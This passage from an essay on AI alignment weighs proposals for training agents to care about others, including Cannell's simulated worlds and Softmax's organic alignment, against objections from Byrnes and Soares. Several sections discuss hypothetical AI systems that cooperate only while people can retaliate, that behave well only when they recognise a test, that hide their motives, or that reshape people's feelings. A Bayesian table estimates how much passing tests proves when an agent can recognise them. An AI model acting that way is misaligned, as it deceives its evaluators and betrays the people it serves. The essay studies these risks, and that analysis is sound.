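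A commenter on Sotala's post asked what the extra component is and whether it would keep working in unfamiliar situations. Sotala replied that he didn't know exactly, but thought a small change to the reward might be enough. Another commenter worried that general concern for agents might not favour humans, and that the system might value insects just as much. The same could happen with software agents. If an AI system gave every agent equal weight and there were 99 software agents for each person, people would get 1% of the total weight.

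Sotala thinks a motive based on simulating others would attach to individuals who exist, which would exclude imaginary beings but not insects or software agents. He also describes the opposite danger, in which the system becomes attached to one person or a small group, as a child does to its parents, and disregards everyone else.

### Organic alignment

Softmax is a San Francisco start-up founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, according to Core Memory's *Emmett Shear Is Back With Softmax*. It hopes that concern for others will come from belonging to a group. Softmax's *Align to flourish* (April 2025) describes "organic alignment" as interdependent individuals coming to share the goal of the whole group's flourishing. Liver cells and muscle cells, for example, do different jobs but both help keep the body alive. Softmax contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which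 an AI system obeys a person or a set of rules and goes wrong whenever that person or those rules go wrong.

Softmax's first goal is to train agents that can align with one another in small groups, in simple game-like worlds. If that works, each group will become a larger agent, and the company will train groups of these larger agents. It hopes to repeat this until the agents can form such groups with humans.

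By October 2026, Softmax was running a platform of multiplayer games for people and their coding agents. Softmax claims on its website that the skills agents learn there "carry into the real world", but gives no evidence. Its *Essays and research* lists essays and position statements, and none of the titles or descriptions mentions experimental results. So Softmax has built places where agents can practise cooperating, but these sources don't show that the practice makes them care about people.

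The closest thing to data is *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), which informally compares language models' answers to a popular online poll. In the poll's scenario, everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. Models that answered quickly often chose blue, while models that reasoned at length more often chose red. Agarwal says the results can't be interpreted conclusively because small changes in wording alter the answers.

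The poll is also a poor measure of concern for others. Suppose there are 100 other voters, and the number who press blue is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Pressing blue saves others only if exactly 50 of them press blue, in which case it saves those 50. It kills the agent if 49 or fewer do, which is 50 times as likely. The agent should therefore press blue only if its λ is above 1, so an agent that cared about others nearly as much as itself would still press red.

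### Evidence for each premise

| Premise | Most relevant evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agents learn what varied partners want | Agents adapted to volunteers in Overcooked and inferred unfamiliar houses in Minecraft | Experimental support, in narrow tasks |
| Some serve those wants for the partner's own sake | Agents trained on others' rewards or choices helped them in simple games | Tested only in small worlds, where helping doesn't prove concern |
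| Simulated tests reveal concern that would survive power | Tests with unfamiliar partners exist, but not with agents that gain overwhelming power | Not tested |
| The disposition extends to humans | Agents adapted to people, but to earn points | Not tested |

The second premise is weaker than it may appear from the table, because those experiments rewarded helpful behaviour from the start. None began with an agent that wanted power for itself and then connected its models of others to its motives. Cannell says that Franzmeyer and colleagues proved the basic idea of maximising another agent's options in simple environments, but that they avoided the key challenge of finding the right circuits in a complex learned model.

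Oliveira and colleagues' donation test doesn't support the fourth premise either, because the researchers specified what counted as helping in the new task. An agent in Cannell's plan would have to recognise for itself what counts as helping.

### Instincts that may be hard to copy

In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes (2022) describes Cannell's proposals as very similar to his own and thinks correlation-guided proxy matching is on the right track. But he expects human social instincts to be more complicated than Cannell does, with perhaps 30 separate innate reactions rather than the five or so Cannell may have in mind. He also thinks the existing neuroscience of morality and emotion doesn't answer the questions an engineer would need answered.

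Cannell replies in the same post that he expects the neuroscience literature to help about as much as it helped deep learning, and that much of the research project is understanding, testing and improving these instincts in simulation. The two therefore disagree mainly about how much work remains.

Nate Soares makes a more basic objection in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), which Sotala quotes. He argues that human kindness took its particular form because of details of the environment where people evolved. People also probably use the same mental machinery to model others as they use for themselves, so imagining someone else's pain can easily be painful. An AI whose mind works differently from a human's would lack this advantage.

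Sotala accepts that evolution shaped the complicated rules about when kindness gives way to envy or fear, but thinks the underlying motive is simple. He adds that language models simulate people fairly well even though their architecture is very different from a human's, and that some autistic people learn to understand others through explicit models.

That reply answers Soares well on understanding, but Soares's point is also about motivation, and a system can predict pain without caring about it. In Kumar and colleagues' trust game, models that expected a fair return from AI users still kept most of their money, so an accurate prediction doesn't ensure that a model will act well on it. Nobody knows how often training among varied partners would make an agent care, because nobody has tried it with agents as capable as those Cannell describes.

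### Power that people could never spend

Cannell suggests that an agent could aim for human empowerment instead of learning everything people value. Byrnes objects that people want power mostly so that they can use it. Suppose a woman saves for ten years to buy a boat. Buying it at any point would leave her with fewer options than keeping the money, so an agent that aimed to maximize her future options would always favor waiting. It might even try to stop her wanting the boat. Byrnes imagines a future in which smart contracts coordinate people better than trust and friendship do, and an AI system removes those feelings because people have more power without them.

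Cannell replies that the agent could aim for people to be empowered by a certain date, such as 2048, whatever they did with that power afterwards. It could also directly learn what people want in the short term, and use a conservative definition of humanity that kept it from changing people too much. Byrnes agrees that a fixed date would avoid this particular problem. But he suspects that if designers chose such additions well, all the benefit would come from them and the empowerment goal would be unnecessary or harmful.

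This exchange weakens the case for using empowerment as a shortcut, because the agent would still have to learn a good deal about what people value, and someone would still have to decide which changes to a person are acceptable.

### Simulated partners unlike people

Partners in a simulation can have very different goals but be alike in ways that people aren't. Cannell expects computer memory to be scarce, so 100 to 1,000 agents could run together only if they shared most of their skills, concepts and memories. An agent could then learn to care only about minds much like its own and still pass every test that used such partners. Cannell proposes spreading copies of the same mind across separate worlds, and warns that too much sharing would produce a hive mind.

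Other common features could also mislead the agent:

| What simulated partners might share | What the agent might learn | Where this fails with people |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of mind | To imagine itself in their place | It has never been tired, ill or old |
| Choices that closely follow their goals | To treat every choice as a preference | Someone keeps smoking after deciding to stop |
| Goals that stay fixed | To serve what a partner wanted at first | Someone changes their mind |
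| Some way of returning favours | To help those who may be useful later | Someone has nothing to offer |

One reply is that human empathy isn't limited to the people who shaped it. Cannell says people sometimes extend it to almost all thinking and living beings, because the brain has general mechanisms for recognising and empowering other agents. People care for pets and try to save whales, but Agarwal points out that human values also coexist with factory farming. If an AI system's regard for people resembled people's regard for animals, it might love a few people and treat most of the rest very badly.

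Designers could vary these features as well as the partners' goals, for example by including partners that forget, contradict themselves, change their minds or think much more slowly than the agent. This would help only with differences the designers thought of. Any they missed could leave a gap like the lack of tomato-using partners in the CoMeDi pool.

### When one side is far stronger

People usually live among others with roughly equal power, which gives them practical reasons to be decent. An AI system might cooperate for the same reasons and stop when people could no longer affect it. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from the opening section, a partner could hold a cheating agent to 1 point per round. A weaker partner can't push the reward down as far, so a selfish agent cooperates only at a higher discount factor γ:

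| Cheating agent's reward in each later round | A selfish agent cooperates if |
|---|---|
| 1 | γ is above 1/3 |
| 2 | γ is above 1/2 |
| 2.5 | γ is above 2/3 |
| 3 or more | Never |

An agent with λ above 1/3 has no reason to start cheating a cooperative partner in any row. But the two agents would look the same in training as long as their partners were strong enough to retaliate. Piche and colleagues' Advantage Alignment agents took more from partners that never punished them, so trained agents can behave differently depending on whether their partners retaliate.

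Softmax's approach seems especially vulnerable to this objection because organic alignment starts from mutual dependence. A commenter on *Alignment first, intelligence later* suggests that organically aligned AI systems could come to see humans as parasites on the group, and says they found nothing by Softmax that addresses this. Agarwal later acknowledged the related danger that agents in a world of many AI systems might learn to hide their motives faster and lock themselves into group behaviour that people can't easily steer. Agarwal replies that such a world may come anyway, and that reputation, audits and institutions can restrain the agents in it. Those restraints also depend on someone being strong enough to enforce them.

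Cannell replies more directly, with a final test that gives one agent complete power over the rest. That is the right situation to test, but each world would be long and expensive to run and would produce only one winner. If 100 winners all chose to save the others, the true rate of betrayal could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Developers would need about 300 winners without a betrayal to lower that limit to 1%.

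### Agents that recognise tests

Even those calculations assume that the winner believes its world is real. Suppose a selfish agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and developers initially think an agent is equally likely to be selfish or caring. The next table shows how confident they should be that it is caring after it passes:

| Chance that a selfish agent recognises a test | After one pass | After ten passes, if it judges each test separately | After ten passes, if it recognises all or none |
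|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 67% | 99.9% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% | 74% | 53% |

More tests help much less if they all share a giveaway, such as a tidy moral choice at the end of a story. Adding tests with different settings would help more than repeating one setting many times.

Current language models have learned from text that describes AI experiments, so they don't have the ignorance that Cannell's test requires. The models in Cassel and colleagues' study rarely mentioned suspecting a test, but unstated suspicions may have affected their behaviour. To measure that effect, researchers would have to change only a model's belief about whether the situation was real.

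Cannell avoids the problem by keeping his agents ignorant, but Byrnes points out that the final system will know about computers, and that training which produces a caring agent in a world without them might produce an uncaring one in ours. Cannell replies that people born in the year 0 and in 2000 differ little in how much they care about others, so a good design should still produce caring agents after a change of that size. However, an AI system would also learn that it was a program, that people could copy or delete it, and that earlier versions had lived in simulations, and people have never had to learn anything like this about themselves.

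Judges could also read the agents' thoughts. Cannell expects brain-like AI to have an inner monologue that people can inspect, though he thinks examining every important decision in detail may take too many resources. Byrnes supports trying this but doubts it would catch everything, because his own inner monologue is full of private terms and words that mean different things at different times. He still wants developers to start building simulated test worlds now, as an extra safeguard for designs they already have good theoretical reasons to trust.
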